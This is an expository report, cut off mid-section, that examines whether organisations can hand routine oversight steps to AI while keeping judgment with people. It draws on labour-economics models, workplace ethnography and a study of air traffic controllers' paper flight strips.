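# Can routine work be split from judgment when oversight is delegated to AI?

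## The assumption, and the terms needed to test it

Oversight work is watching or checking the work of a person, machine or organisation so that someone finds the faults and acts on them. Auditors, control-room operators and programmers who review one another's code all do it. Organisations now give parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), usually assuming that the AI will do the routine steps and people will still make the judgments.

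Banks divided their work in a similar way decades ago, with machines handling most ordinary cases and people deciding the rest. *Upstairs Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) describes a large American bank, which it calls Cabot, that took in 2.8 million cheques a day in 1998. Machines read and sorted the cheques, and clerks keyed in the amounts that the software could not read. About 3 percent of cheques went upstairs to an exceptions department, where clerks compared signatures on large cheques, carried out customers' orders to stop payments, and dealt with accounts that held too little money to cover a cheque.

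In this report, "split" means the same arrangement with AI doing the routine steps of oversight. It assumes both that an organisation can take the routine steps away from people without harming their judgment, and that the judgment will then stay with people. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Reviewers may keep every decision but decide less well because they lack something the routine steps used to give them. Or their judgment may be unharmed, but AI may end up making the decisions too.

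A routine step is a part of the work that its designers believe, perhaps wrongly, they can specify in advance and have done the same way each time. Judgment is deciding what matters and what to do when no stated rule settles the case. Tasks are separable when an organisation can give one to a different worker or machine without changing how well the others are done.

### Jobs as sets of tasks

The idea that routine work is the part machines can do owes much to labour economics. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) treats a job as a set of tasks and defines a task as routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. One of its examples, monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, is itself a form of oversight. Record-keeping and calculation are also routine, while medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing people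 are not. A single task can also have both routine and non-routine parts, as when an on-board computer directs a taxi that a person drives.

Autor and colleagues made three assumptions. Computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in nonroutine ones. Routine and nonroutine work are imperfect substitutes for each other. And more routine input makes nonroutine work more productive, as when a thorough computer search of the literature improves a lawyer's research. They wrote the model as a production function:

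Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. R and C are added together, so a unit of computer capital does the same work as a unit of routine labour. The extra output from one more unit of nonroutine labour is β × ((R + C)/N)^(1−β), which rises as C rises. If β is one half, quadrupling R + C while N stays fixed doubles this extra output.

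Routine input enters this formula only as the sum R + C, so it makes no difference whether a worker or a computer supplies it. In the model, a lawyer who has read the cases and a lawyer who has received a machine's list of them are equally good at the nonroutine part. Each worker's ability at each kind of task is also fixed, so giving up routine work does not weaken anyone's judgment, and beginners do not need routine work to acquire judgment. Autor and colleagues therefore assumed that the tasks were separable in the sense that matters for oversight. That simplification was reasonable for explaining the demand for educated workers, and economists have since modelled jobs whose tasks depend on one another.

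Their data, which run from 1960 to 1998, are good evidence that people in American industries that computerised quickly did less routine work and more nonroutine work. The model could account for about 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. But the data measure only how much of each kind of task jobs contained, not whether people did the remaining work better or worse.

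### Knowledge that people cannot state

Tacit knowledge is skill that people use but cannot fully state, usually learned by doing the work beside others. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." He gave the example of a driver's skill, which schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace. Autor and colleagues saw tacit knowledge as the limit of automation, because programmers cannot write down the rules for a task if nobody can state them.

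They put reading scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque beyond that limit. Yet by 1999, software at Cabot Bank was identifying the amounts on about 57 percent of imaged cheques, printed and handwritten combined. The 2003 paper acknowledges in a footnote that engineers were developing pattern-recognition software, but adds that it had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

It has since played a very large part. In machine learning, engineers give a system many examples and the system adjusts itself until it reproduces the pattern in them, so nobody has to state the rule. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied how this affects unstated skill in an ordinary workplace. They followed 5,172 customer support agents working for a large software company, some of whom received an AI assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021.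 The assistant used a GPT-family language model to suggest replies during each chat, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers trained it on past conversations, labeled by outcome and by whether the company counted the agent as a top performer. They wrote no rule for when to ask a further question or how to calm an angry customer.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents before and after they received the assistant with agents who did not have it, and estimated a 15 percent rise in problems solved per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones. These results fit the idea that the assistant passed on the better agents' tacit knowledge, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from who gained and how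 their wording changed.

The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, not the most routine ones. Chats about moderately rare problems became 14 percent shorter, compared with 11 percent for the rarest problems and about 10 percent for payroll, taxes and account access, which made up half of all chats. Help with routine requests is worth less because even a novice knows how to do things like reset a password.

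As a result, "routine", "codifiable" and "automatable" no longer describe roughly the same work. Routine work is done the same way each time, codifiable work follows rules that someone can write down, and automatable work can be done by a machine. AI can now do work that nobody has codified, such as drafting contracts and diagnosing problems. A model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs starts from this change, and Autor (2026) summarises it in the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used language models to score about 19,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations for how open they are to automation. Management and scientific and technical occupations scored as the most exposed, and the scores had no positive relation to indices from before large language models. The scores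 are ratings of task descriptions and don't measure actual automation, but they show that whether work is routine has become a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

In 2003, one could expect judgment to stay with people because computers could not do it. Technical limits no longer guarantee this split between routine work and judgment, so people now keep the judgment only where an organisation chooses to leave it with them or a regulator requires it.

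### Watching the work itself

A job description lists the steps managers think the work consists of. Workplace ethnography is a way to find out what else the work involves. A researcher spends a long time in a workplace, watching and recording what people do and asking them about it, then describes how they do the work in practice.

Suchman (1983) applied this sort of attention to office procedures, and argued that no written procedure is complete and that working out what it means in the case at hand is part of carrying it out. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) extended the argument to machines by studying people using a Xerox copier with a built-in expert system to help them. The system treated its users as people carrying out a plan. Suchman recalled in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* that users did refer to plans but had to fit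 them to whatever was happening at the machine, and that the expert system had too little access to what they were doing to follow them. If Suchman is right, some steps that look routine on paper require judgment. An organisation that automates such a step removes that judgment, or fixes its result in advance, without having decided to.

Even a glance can be part of skilled work, though few job descriptions would list it as a task. Goodwin (1996), in *Seeing as a Situated Activity*, drew on a long study that Suchman had begun at a midsized airport, and showed that how staff look at an aeroplane depends on the organisation's practices and the tools around them.

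Ethnographers can show that clerks use a step for something its designers never listed, but they cannot establish by watching how much worse decisions would be without it, or whether people would soon find the same information some other way. That takes a comparison with a workplace that has dropped the step. Researchers who look for hidden skill also risk finding it everywhere. *Plans and Situated Actions* needs further caution because, as Anderson points out in a discussion of ethnography and system design, it is not strictly a classical ethnography.

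### Five possible losses, and one gain

Context loss is what the person judging doesn't know because someone or something else did the earlier steps. It was severe at Cabot Bank. Customers short of cash would sometimes write several cheques and then order the bank to stop payment on them. A single large cheque could then reach three clerks, one for the overdraft, one for the stopped payment and one for the signature. Each clerk saw only part of the case, so the bank might wrongly charge the customer two fees. When managers gave each clerk all the exceptions on an account, the staff needed for the same 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530.

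That division was between clerks, with no AI involved, and the figures measure staffing, not the quality of decisions. The researchers also had no comparison bank, and some other banks kept the narrow jobs. Downstairs at Cabot, managers used the bank's new cheque-imaging system to split one job into several, and the number of workers per million cheques fell from 67 to 53. Dividing the work succeeded on one floor but not the other, which is a good reason to distrust any general answer about "routine work".

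A sorting error is a case that needed judgment but was classed as routine, so no person examined it. Cabot's clerks verified signatures only on cheques above a certain amount. They would have missed a forged signature on a small cheque, however good they were at spotting forgeries.

Vigilance loss is the fall in attention when a person watches a system that rarely fails. Skill decay is the decline of an ability that a trained person no longer practises. Training loss is the failure of beginners to acquire judgment because the simple work that taught it is gone. Autor asks whether people can gain judgment without the "grunt work" that AI increasingly does for them. Training loss may stay hidden until the experienced staff retire, whereas context loss and sorting errors can appear on the first day.

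All five conflict with the claim that removing routine steps frees attention for the cases that need it. Cabot also offers some support for this claim. Its exceptions department went from needing 530 people to 470 once clerks could call up images of cheques instead of searching through boxes of paper. The clerks had learned little about the customer from searching, and dropping the searches did no apparent harm.

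### What would count as evidence

Each claim predicts something that researchers could observe.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Freed attention | People find more faults, or as many in less time, once the routine steps are gone | The saved time goes into more cases, and people find no more faults |
| Context loss | People given prepared cases decide worse than people who did the earlier steps themselves | Both groups decide the same cases equally well |
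| Sorting error | Experts who re-examine a sample of cleared cases find serious faults | They find no more than people miss when they review everything |
| Vigilance loss | People miss more faults as the system's failures become rarer | Detection holds steady when failures are rare |
| Skill decay | Trained people do worse without the AI than before they had it, while a group that never had it does not decline | Their unaided performance holds or improves |
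| Training loss | Years later, people who began with AI judge worse than people who began with the simple work | The two groups judge equally well |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for skill decay during periods when the assistant crashed. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than before they had it, which suggests that they had learned from it. Agents who had often departed from its suggestions showed no such gain. However, the outages were rare and not random, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the customers' problems were solved.

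Good evidence also needs an independent record of which faults were present, and a comparison group. Autor criticizes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy for lacking both. For oversight, the comparison should include the AI working alone, because adding a person does not always improve the results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

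A better test of whether judgment has stayed with people than asking who has the final say is to measure how often they overrule the AI, and whether they are right when they do. The support agents always had the final say, but the most skilled followed the assistant increasingly often over the months, even though its suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work.

Most experiments on AI at work help little with this. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) sorted such studies by how much knowledge and context the task required, how clear its goal was and how much it depended on other tasks. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Oversight often depends on earlier steps and on knowing the context, so much of the useful evidence has to come from workplaces, where controlled comparisons are harder to make.

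## Economic models of jobs whose tasks depend on one another

If a reviewer's tasks are separable, automating one saves the time the reviewer spent on it. Suppose a compliance officer spends an hour on each new supplier: twenty minutes collecting documents, twenty comparing them with the company's rules, and twenty deciding whether to approve the supplier. If software takes over the collecting and the officer does the other two tasks as quickly and as well as before, each review takes forty minutes. Automating the comparison too would save another twenty. The total saving doesn't depend on which task the company automates first or the order in which the officer used to do them.

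In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas writes that the standard approach to automation treats a job's tasks as independent of one another. Measures of a job's "exposure" to AI rely on this assumption, because they add up the tasks that AI could do and treat the total as a guide to how much the job will change. Imas calls the assumption "almost certainly wrong for most real-world jobs". In 2026 several economists published models that drop it. They mostly wanted to predict wages and employment, but each model also implies something about whether reviewers who give up the routine steps will judge better or worse.

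### When freed time goes to the remaining tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 idea that in some kinds of production, one bad part spoils the whole. Kremer named the idea after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Much oversight works this way. A reviewer will miss a fault if they collect the right documents but misread them, or if they could read them perfectly but never receive them.

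In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. Imas sets out the algebra. A worker divides h hours evenly among n tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds p to its quality. Output is then:

(p × h/n)^n

The firm now automates k of the tasks with machines that do each one at quality a. The worker spreads the same h hours over the tasks that remain, and output becomes:

a^k × (p × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

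Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. The machine may do its tasks worse than the person did, but the person has more time for the remaining tasks, and the improvements in those tasks multiply. When the firm automates a single task, output rises as long as the machine's quality is more than ((n − 1)/n)^(n − 1) of the person's previous quality on that task, where n is the number of tasks in the job. That fraction is one half for a job with two tasks and four ninths for a job with three, and it falls towards 0.37 as the number of tasks grows.

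This is the claim about freed attention in mathematical form, and it depends on three assumptions. First, quality has to keep rising with time spent, which it may not for a reviewer who made up their mind after ten minutes. Second, the worker has to spend the freed time on the same case, but an employer may prefer to assign more cases. Third, p has to stay the same no matter who did the earlier tasks, which means assuming that no context is lost.

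Gans and Goldfarb derive these results from theory. *Automation Enables Specialization* offers some support from a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, though their work did not involve oversight. The cashiers alternated between their usual job of scanning purchases and collecting payment and a job in which they only scanned. Their scanning productivity rose by more than 10 percent when they only scanned, and the researchers ruled out learning and differences between customers as explanations. But collecting a payment teaches a cashier nothing that helps with scanning the next basket, so the experiment could not show what happens when one task informs another. Imas offers radiology as an example of focus in practice, citing more than 870 approved AI tools and a survey in which 66 percent of doctors used at least one. Those figures show that doctors have adopted AI, but not that they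 now do the rest of their work better.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that judgment will stay with people. Imas points out that a firm that spends $10 million to automate one of twenty tasks still has to pay somebody to do the other nineteen, but spending the same sum to automate the last remaining task saves the whole wage. A company that has automated every routine step of a review therefore has a stronger reason to automate the judgment as well.

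### When doing one task makes a person better at another

In *Workflows and Automation*, the economist Philip Trammell drops the assumption that p stays the same. In his model, doing a task makes a worker more productive at that task and related ones. He suggests this may be why employers hire people for whole jobs instead of buying each task separately.

Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* quotes Trammell's example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI takes over the writing and the programmer debugs its code as fast as their own, the work takes half a day. If they are only 80 percent as productive with code they did not write, debugging takes 62.5 percent of the day, and the time saved falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. If they are half as productive, debugging takes the whole day and the AI saves no time.

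In Trammell's model, workers can respond to this by continuing to do some of the tasks that a machine could do, because doing so keeps them good at the tasks the machine can't do. Automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group therefore adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds much more, because workers no longer need the knowledge they gained by doing the early tasks. This is the least favourable result for an organisation that wants to automate only the routine half of a review, since the gains from automating the first half are the smallest.

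In Trammell's model, a reviewer who opens the original documents after software has summarised them may be doing the sensible thing, even if managers find it annoying or think it wastes the tool. If so, a manager who cuts the time for rereading will get worse decisions. The rereading could also be habit or distrust. Comparing the decisions of reviewers who reread with those of similar reviewers who don't would help to tell these explanations apart.

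Trammell's result is also theoretical, though he cites Shen and Tamkin's experiment on programmers as support. The existence of bundled jobs is weak evidence for his result, because employers could have other reasons to keep tasks together.

### An illustration with three steps

A small example with invented numbers combines the effects of focus and spillovers. A review has three steps. The quality of each step equals the share of the reviewer's time it gets, and the quality of the review is the product of the three. A person who does everything gives each step a third of their time, so the quality of the review is (1/3)^3, or about 0.037. This number is useful only as a baseline for comparison.

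A machine now does the first step at quality a. The person gives half their time to each of the other two, so the review has quality a × 1/2 × 1/2, or a/4, which is higher than 0.037 when a is above about 0.15. The person used to achieve 0.33 on the first step, so the organisation gains even from a machine that is much worse at it than the person was.

Suppose instead that reviewers who skip the first step are only half as productive at the other two, because they know less about the case. Each of those steps then has quality 1/4, and the review has quality a/16. Now a has to exceed about 0.59, so the machine must be nearly twice as good at the first step as the person was.

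| What happens when the machine does step one | Quality of the review | The split pays if a exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The freed time goes to the other two steps | a/4 | 0.15 |
| The freed time goes to other cases | a/9 | 0.33 |
| The freed time goes to the other two steps, but productivity at them halves | a/16 | 0.59 |
| The freed time goes to other cases, and productivity halves | a/36 | 1.33 |

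No machine can meet the condition in the last row, because perfect quality is 1. An employer who takes the freed time away from reviewers who have also lost context will get worse reviews, however good the software is. (Such an employer does get more reviews, and may think the exchange worthwhile.)

Whether the split helps depends heavily on the size of the spillover. If the machine is exactly as good as the person at the first step, and the freed time stays with the case, the split helps as long as reviewers keep more than two thirds of their productivity at the other two steps. If they keep less than about 38 percent, even a perfect machine doesn't help. Reviewers could also become more productive, since they may be fresher for the decision if they no longer have to search through boxes of paper. Deciding whether to split a particular kind of review therefore requires measuring the spillover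 there.

### What makes a job costly to break up

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) ask in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* when an employer will separate two tasks. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help the worker with one of them or do it alone while a person does the other. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs little, so AI takes one over and the person's job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle, AI improves the worker's performance, but the worker still does both tasks.

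*AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'*, a short summary of their argument by the news aggregator Briefly, gives three reasons why separating tasks can be costly: one person must accept liability for all of them, they require shared context, or doing one improves performance at another. Garicano gave a slightly different list in a July 2026 talk. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), it included knowledge spillovers, actions that must be synchronized, and results that employers can only measure for the tasks together.

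For oversight, it matters which of these reasons keeps the tasks in one job. Where the tasks share context or one improves another, separating them makes the decisions worse, and an employer who notices this will keep them together. Liability gives an employer a reason to keep a person in the job, but it doesn't give that person any knowledge of the case. An auditor who signs an opinion may be answerable for steps that software carried out and that the auditor never looked at. Joint measurement makes it hard to trace errors. When a reviewer clears a file that conceals a fraud, the employer may be unable to tell whether the collecting or the deciding went wrong, and so can't easily hold the supplier of the collecting software to account.

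A strong bundle can therefore protect a reviewer's job without protecting the reviewer's judgment. Garicano points to radiologists, whose pay and hiring are high ten years after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that machines would displace them. This supports the prediction about jobs but does not show which of the causes was responsible. Garicano acknowledged in the talk that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking.

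Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models the cost of handing a case over. An employer has to pay for the most expert task in a job, even while the expert is doing simple tasks. Giving the simple tasks to someone else avoids this expense, but whoever receives the case must reconstruct the earlier work. Employers balance these two costs when deciding which tasks to group into a job.

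An employer that minimises costs will accept more context loss from AI than from a junior colleague, because AI is cheaper. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and a junior colleague $40, and either needs an hour to prepare a file. Delegating the preparation to the junior saves money only if the expert then needs less than 36 minutes to reconstruct what the junior learned. If AI prepares the file for almost nothing, delegating saves money even if reconstruction takes the expert 59 minutes.

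That calculation counts only the time the expert spends on reconstruction. An expert who doesn't know that something is missing will spend no time looking for it, so the arrangement will seem efficient until somebody discovers the fault.

Gans finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, so that its output can pass to anyone. If operating the machine requires context that a worker already has, automation can instead widen that worker's job. AI that reduces context loss can also reunite separated tasks, even if it does none of them itself. Cabot Bank's managers reunited tasks when they gave each clerk all the exceptions on an account, and an AI system that showed one reviewer the full history of a case might make similar changes worthwhile elsewhere. A less welcome result of the model is that protecting the expert's bundle of tasks can preserve the top job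 while eliminating the less expert one below it. That matters for how beginners learn, which economists treat in separate models such as the one in *Automation Learning and Career Dynamics*.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI is regrouping tasks in these ways in real projects, as Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) note in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. The researchers, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, studied job postings on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Postings related to AI asked for slightly more tasks on average than other postings, and more often combined tasks that clients had seldom requested together before generative AI. These data show what clients ask for, but not whether a freelancer who does all the tasks works better than several who share them.

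### Checking only the end of a chain

In many proposals for AI oversight, a person checks a finished result instead of starting work from a prepared file. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a fixed sequence of required steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the output. AI can also do several consecutive steps, called a "chain", with a person checking only the output of the last one.

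Checking a step takes time t, and AI succeeds at the step with probability q. If it fails, the worker has it try again and checks again, so a single AI step takes t/q of human time on average. In a chain of AI steps, the worker checks only the last one, so the average human time is that step's checking time divided by the product of all the steps' success probabilities. A longer chain is less likely to succeed, but it still needs only one check per attempt.

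Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check of the AI's output | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two cost less by hand and the third costs less with AI, for a total of 35.4. If the AI does all three in a chain, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. The AI fails at the second step 70 percent of the time, and a person would do that step on its own at lower cost. Using the AI for it is still cheapest overall, because the step lies between two others and interrupting the chain would cost more than the extra attempts.

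If the second step needs judgment, this result contradicts the assumption that judgment will stay with people. A firm that minimises its costs may automate a judgment because of where it falls in the sequence, even though people are better at it. The change may also be sudden, because in the model small improvements in AI often change nothing until they make automating a longer chain of steps worthwhile, and then several steps move to AI at once.

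The calculation assumes that the check at the end reveals a failure anywhere in the chain and takes the same time however long the chain is. Demirer and colleagues mention in a footnote that checking time could grow with the chain's length, and argue that chains would still save work if that time grew slowly enough. For oversight, a check that misses failures is a more serious problem than one that takes longer. For example, software can leave out the one invoice that mattered and still produce a clear, consistent report on a set of accounts.

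If the person checking the chain in the example notices only nine out of ten failures, about 22 percent of the results they accept will be wrong. If a person had done the first two steps correctly by hand and used AI only for the third, about 1 percent of the results accepted under the same check would be wrong. Missing failures also reduces the average checking time from 15.6 to 12.1, because the person accepts some failed attempts and stops sooner, so a manager who recorded only time would conclude that the process had improved.

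The order of the steps matters as well as their number. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. Each of the easier steps takes 8 units of time by hand and would take 8.6 (6/0.7) with AI, so neither is worth automating alone. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI can do both in a chain, which takes 12.2 units instead of 16. If harder steps separate them, the fastest plan uses no AI. Reviewers face this second situation when they look something up, decide what it means, and then look up something else. Even if half of their job is routine, the organisation could find nothing worth handing over.

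Over a longer period, firms in the model can also change which tasks each job includes. A broader job requires more skills and so a higher wage, while dividing the work requires more hand-offs between people. AI reduces the skill a broad job needs, but it can also make hand-offs cheaper. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that jobs could become broader or narrower.

Their evidence is more extensive than that behind the other models. They combined ratings of which tasks AI could do with data on what people use Anthropic's AI for. They took the order of steps partly from business processes documented by practitioners, and partly from sequences that a language model generated for the tasks in US occupations. AI did consecutive steps far more often than chance would predict. Similar steps were more likely to be done with AI in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps. Where the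 steps suited to AI were scattered, it did a smaller share of the work, even after the researchers accounted for the number of such steps. These results fit the theory, although neighbouring steps may also share features that make them easy to automate, such as using the same files. The data don't measure how well people check the end of a chain.

Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, provides some evidence from a task close to oversight. Before a large company buys or builds software, specialists review the proposal for security, legal problems, cost and so on. Canale generated 300 artificial projects and had three AI models do the reviews. To pass a review, a model had to reach the right decision and record the right findings and evidence, within the authority it had been given. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 95 percent of individual reviews but passed every review on only 77 percent of projects.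 The corresponding figures were 83 and 42 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 74 and 25 percent for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. Projects needed between five and six reviews on average, so modest error rates accumulated much as they do in a chain.

An ordinary program that applied the supplied rules to the supplied facts passed all 1,700 reviews. The reviews in this test were therefore routine, and conventional software did them better than language models. Real proposals don't arrive as tidy facts with a complete set of rules, and Canale treats recovering facts from messier documents as a separate question.

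Canale also explains why automating most cases can increase the amount of human work. Suppose 100 reviews used to take 100 hours, and the 20 hardest took 40 of those hours. AI takes over the 80 easier reviews, which frees 60 hours. If checking each of those reviews takes half an hour, people spend 40 hours on checking. If the hard cases also take 50% longer, because reviewers have lost the practice or context that the easy ones gave them, they add another 20 hours. The total is then back to 100 hours, and maintaining the software and correcting its mistakes would add more. These figures are only an illustration, and Canale did not measure human hours in a real organisation.

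### Prediction and judgment

The models so far treat judgment as one more task with a quality and a cost. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines it more narrowly, dividing a decision into prediction, which uses available information to produce missing information, and judgment, which works out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. When a bank receives a card payment, it uses prediction to estimate the chance of fraud, and judgment to decide how bad refusing an honest customer would be compared with approving a fraudulent payment.

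If the bank can settle the second question in advance, it can write the answer into software and automate the whole decision. Agrawal and colleagues explain self-driving cars similarly: engineers can specify beforehand what a car should do in each situation, so predicting the situation is enough. When nobody can say beforehand what matters, a person has to see the case and think about it. Prediction still helps because it identifies the situation, so the person doesn't have to think about all the others. Prediction and judgment are therefore usually complements, and the work splits naturally between a machine that predicts and a person who judges.

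Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines would handle the most common cases, because experience has shown what to do in them, and that people would judge cases of middling frequency. The rarest cases would also go to machines, because nobody knows what to do in them and software can apply a default as well as a person can. In oversight, an unfamiliar kind of fault is likely to be in this last group. Much then depends on whether the default is to stop and investigate or to let the case through.

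In a slightly earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show that better prediction makes one kind of judgment more valuable and another less. In an example that meets their conditions, half of all projects are sound. Approving a sound project is worth 14, approving an unsound one is worth 0, and holding a project back is worth 10. Without a prediction, approval is worth 7 on average, so the reviewer holds everything back. Noticing a hidden drawback changes nothing, because the reviewer would have held the project back anyway. Noticing a hidden benefit that adds 8 if the project is sound raises the average value of approval to 11, so the reviewer approves the project.

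When a machine correctly reports that a project is sound, approval is worth 14. A hidden benefit no longer affects the decision, but a hidden drawback of 8 does, because it reduces the value of approval to 6. As prediction improves, people approve more often, and the judgment that matters is noticing reasons to stop. This is a large part of an overseer's job, so in this model better AI makes good overseers more valuable.

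The paper then lets the person choose how many kinds of case to monitor. The more they monitor, the worse they are at noticing hidden drawbacks in any one of them. The best policy is to concentrate on the kinds where judgment matters most and accept the machine's prediction in the rest, including some where the person would have decided better. Agrawal and colleagues say that the machine then has "real authority", although the person keeps formal authority over everything. If cases where judgment matters a lot become more common, the person monitors fewer kinds and the machine decides more of them. The model assumes the person is fully motivated, so these results don't come from the incentive problems studied in models of vigilance.

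An organisation could therefore truthfully report that people have the final say on every case, even though many cases receive no human judgment. Some of those cases would be sorting errors as defined here, but the policy that produced them might still be the best available to people with limited attention.

The division into prediction and judgment has a weakness, however. Both papers assume that a person who receives a prediction judges as well as one who worked it out, much as the older models assumed that tasks were separable. A safety inspector who walks through a factory to estimate the risk of an accident may also learn that the workers are afraid of their manager. If a machine estimates the risk from sensor data instead, the inspector gets the prediction without that information, which would have informed the judgment.

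Agrawal and colleagues question another of their assumptions, that only people can judge. Each time a person overrules a machine, the decision becomes data from which the machine can learn to predict what the person would do. They mention three obstacles: rare events supply too few examples, privacy keeps some data out of reach, and workers may sabotage the training of their own replacements. AI has since learned many skills that nobody wrote down, so for common kinds of cases, the idea that machines can learn to predict human judgment now looks stronger than the assumption that only people can judge. They also note that their model leaves out biases in human judgment. Where people judge badly, an organisation loses less by letting the machine decide.

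The papers support the division with reasoning and examples such as card fraud and radiology. They do not test whether people who receive a machine's prediction judge as well as people who make their own.

### What nobody has measured for oversight work

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks for data on how workers use their time before and after they adopt AI, and for measures of the quality of the tasks that remain. Those would be a good start, but the models also need the following quantities, which none of the papers measured for real oversight work. Nobody else appears to have measured them in the form the models require.

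| Quantity | Why it matters | Nearest evidence in these papers |
|---|---|---|
| How much a reviewer's decisions improve with extra time on the same case | The focus mechanism depends on it | Cashiers' scanning speed |
| How much worse reviewers decide when they have not done the earlier steps | It can reverse the result of the three-step example | The programming experiment that Trammell cites |
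| How long it takes to reconstruct a case, and how much reviewers never recover | It sets the cost of a hand-off | None |
| How often a check of the final result reveals a failure in an earlier step | Chains are safe only if it is high | None |
| Total human hours, including checks, exceptions, corrections and maintenance | Automating most cases may save no work | Canale's calculations |
| How often reviewers accept a prediction without examining the case, and what they would have found | It shows who is really deciding | None |

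Comparing the number of faults that reviewers find with and without AI won't provide the second quantity. In the three-step example, a machine with a quality of 0.59 exactly offsets a halving of the reviewer's productivity, so review quality stays at 0.037. A study that measured only the final result would find no difference, and researchers might conclude that the reviewers had lost nothing. Only the direct test for context loss, with and without the earlier steps, would reveal the loss.

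## Air traffic control: did writing on paper strips matter?

For decades, air traffic controllers wrote on slips of paper while they watched the radar. Engineers wanted to automate the paperwork, but ethnographers replied that it was part of how controllers made decisions. Psychologists then took the paper away from some controllers to see what would happen. This is close to the direct test of context loss needed for the economic models. The planned replacement was ordinary software, not AI, but the engineers separated clerical steps from judgment much as organisations do now when they adopt AI.

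### The strip and the plan to replace it

Controllers who handle aircraft cruising between airports work in large centres, each responsible for a region of airspace divided into sectors. They have to notice when two aircraft will come too close and tell a pilot to turn, climb or slow down. Radar shows them where the aircraft are now. For much of the other information they needed, they used the flight progress strip, a small piece of paper with up to 31 details about one flight, such as its call sign, altitude and route (Vortac, Edwards and colleagues, 1994, *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control*). A printer produced the strip before the aircraft reached the sector. The controller put it in a plastic holder, stacked it with the others beside the radar screen, and moved it to a second stack when the aircraft arrived.

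From then on the controller kept changing the strip. Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* explains the marks on a strip for an Air France flight from Bordeaux to Paris. The controller had circled the code for Orly airport to show that the flight would land there, and underlined a new altitude of 25,000 feet once the pilot had agreed to it. A "V" over one of the radio beacons on the route meant that the pilot could fly straight to it and skip the two before it. Controllers also pushed strips sideways out of line as reminders, and put the strips of two conflicting aircraft next to each other. Some of the writing was compulsory, because the strip was the legal record of what the controller had done.

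In the early 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to replace the strips with an electronic display. The computer would post entries automatically, and controllers would type in changes. French engineers had similar plans. Mackay found that they based their designs on official rules and written documentation, divided the work into separate tasks, and thought that strips mattered because of the information printed on them. One engineering manager called strips "old-fashioned". Mackay also quotes an American paper that argued that removing them would "relieve controllers of time-consuming activities that do not enhance job performance".

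### What the ethnographers saw

Ethnographers who observed the control rooms thought the engineers had misunderstood the work. Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, sociologists working with computer scientists on air traffic control systems, warned in *From ethnographic record to system design* (1992) that an engineering approach could overlook some features of cooperative work. According to the University of St Andrews' *Artifact as an Audit Trail*, a summary of their fieldwork, each person at a control position wrote on the strips in a different colour, so anyone could see how a flight had reached its present state and who had changed what. A strip sticking out of the rack was a sign to the whole group of a possible problem.

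*Faltering from ethnography to design by Bentley* (2020), a later commentary on this research, puts the argument more strongly. Controllers checked one another's work as they passed strips around, and a designer who analysed the job as a list of tasks would have removed those checks without noticing. On this view, replacing the collaboration for efficiency would make the system worse.

Mackay made the most detailed case. The study followed one team at the Athis Mons centre near Paris for four months, including nights and weekends, and produced detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work, almost 50 of them on video. Mackay then compared eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands, though visits to the other seven lasted from a few hours to two days. Mackay suggests four ways handling strips could help controllers.

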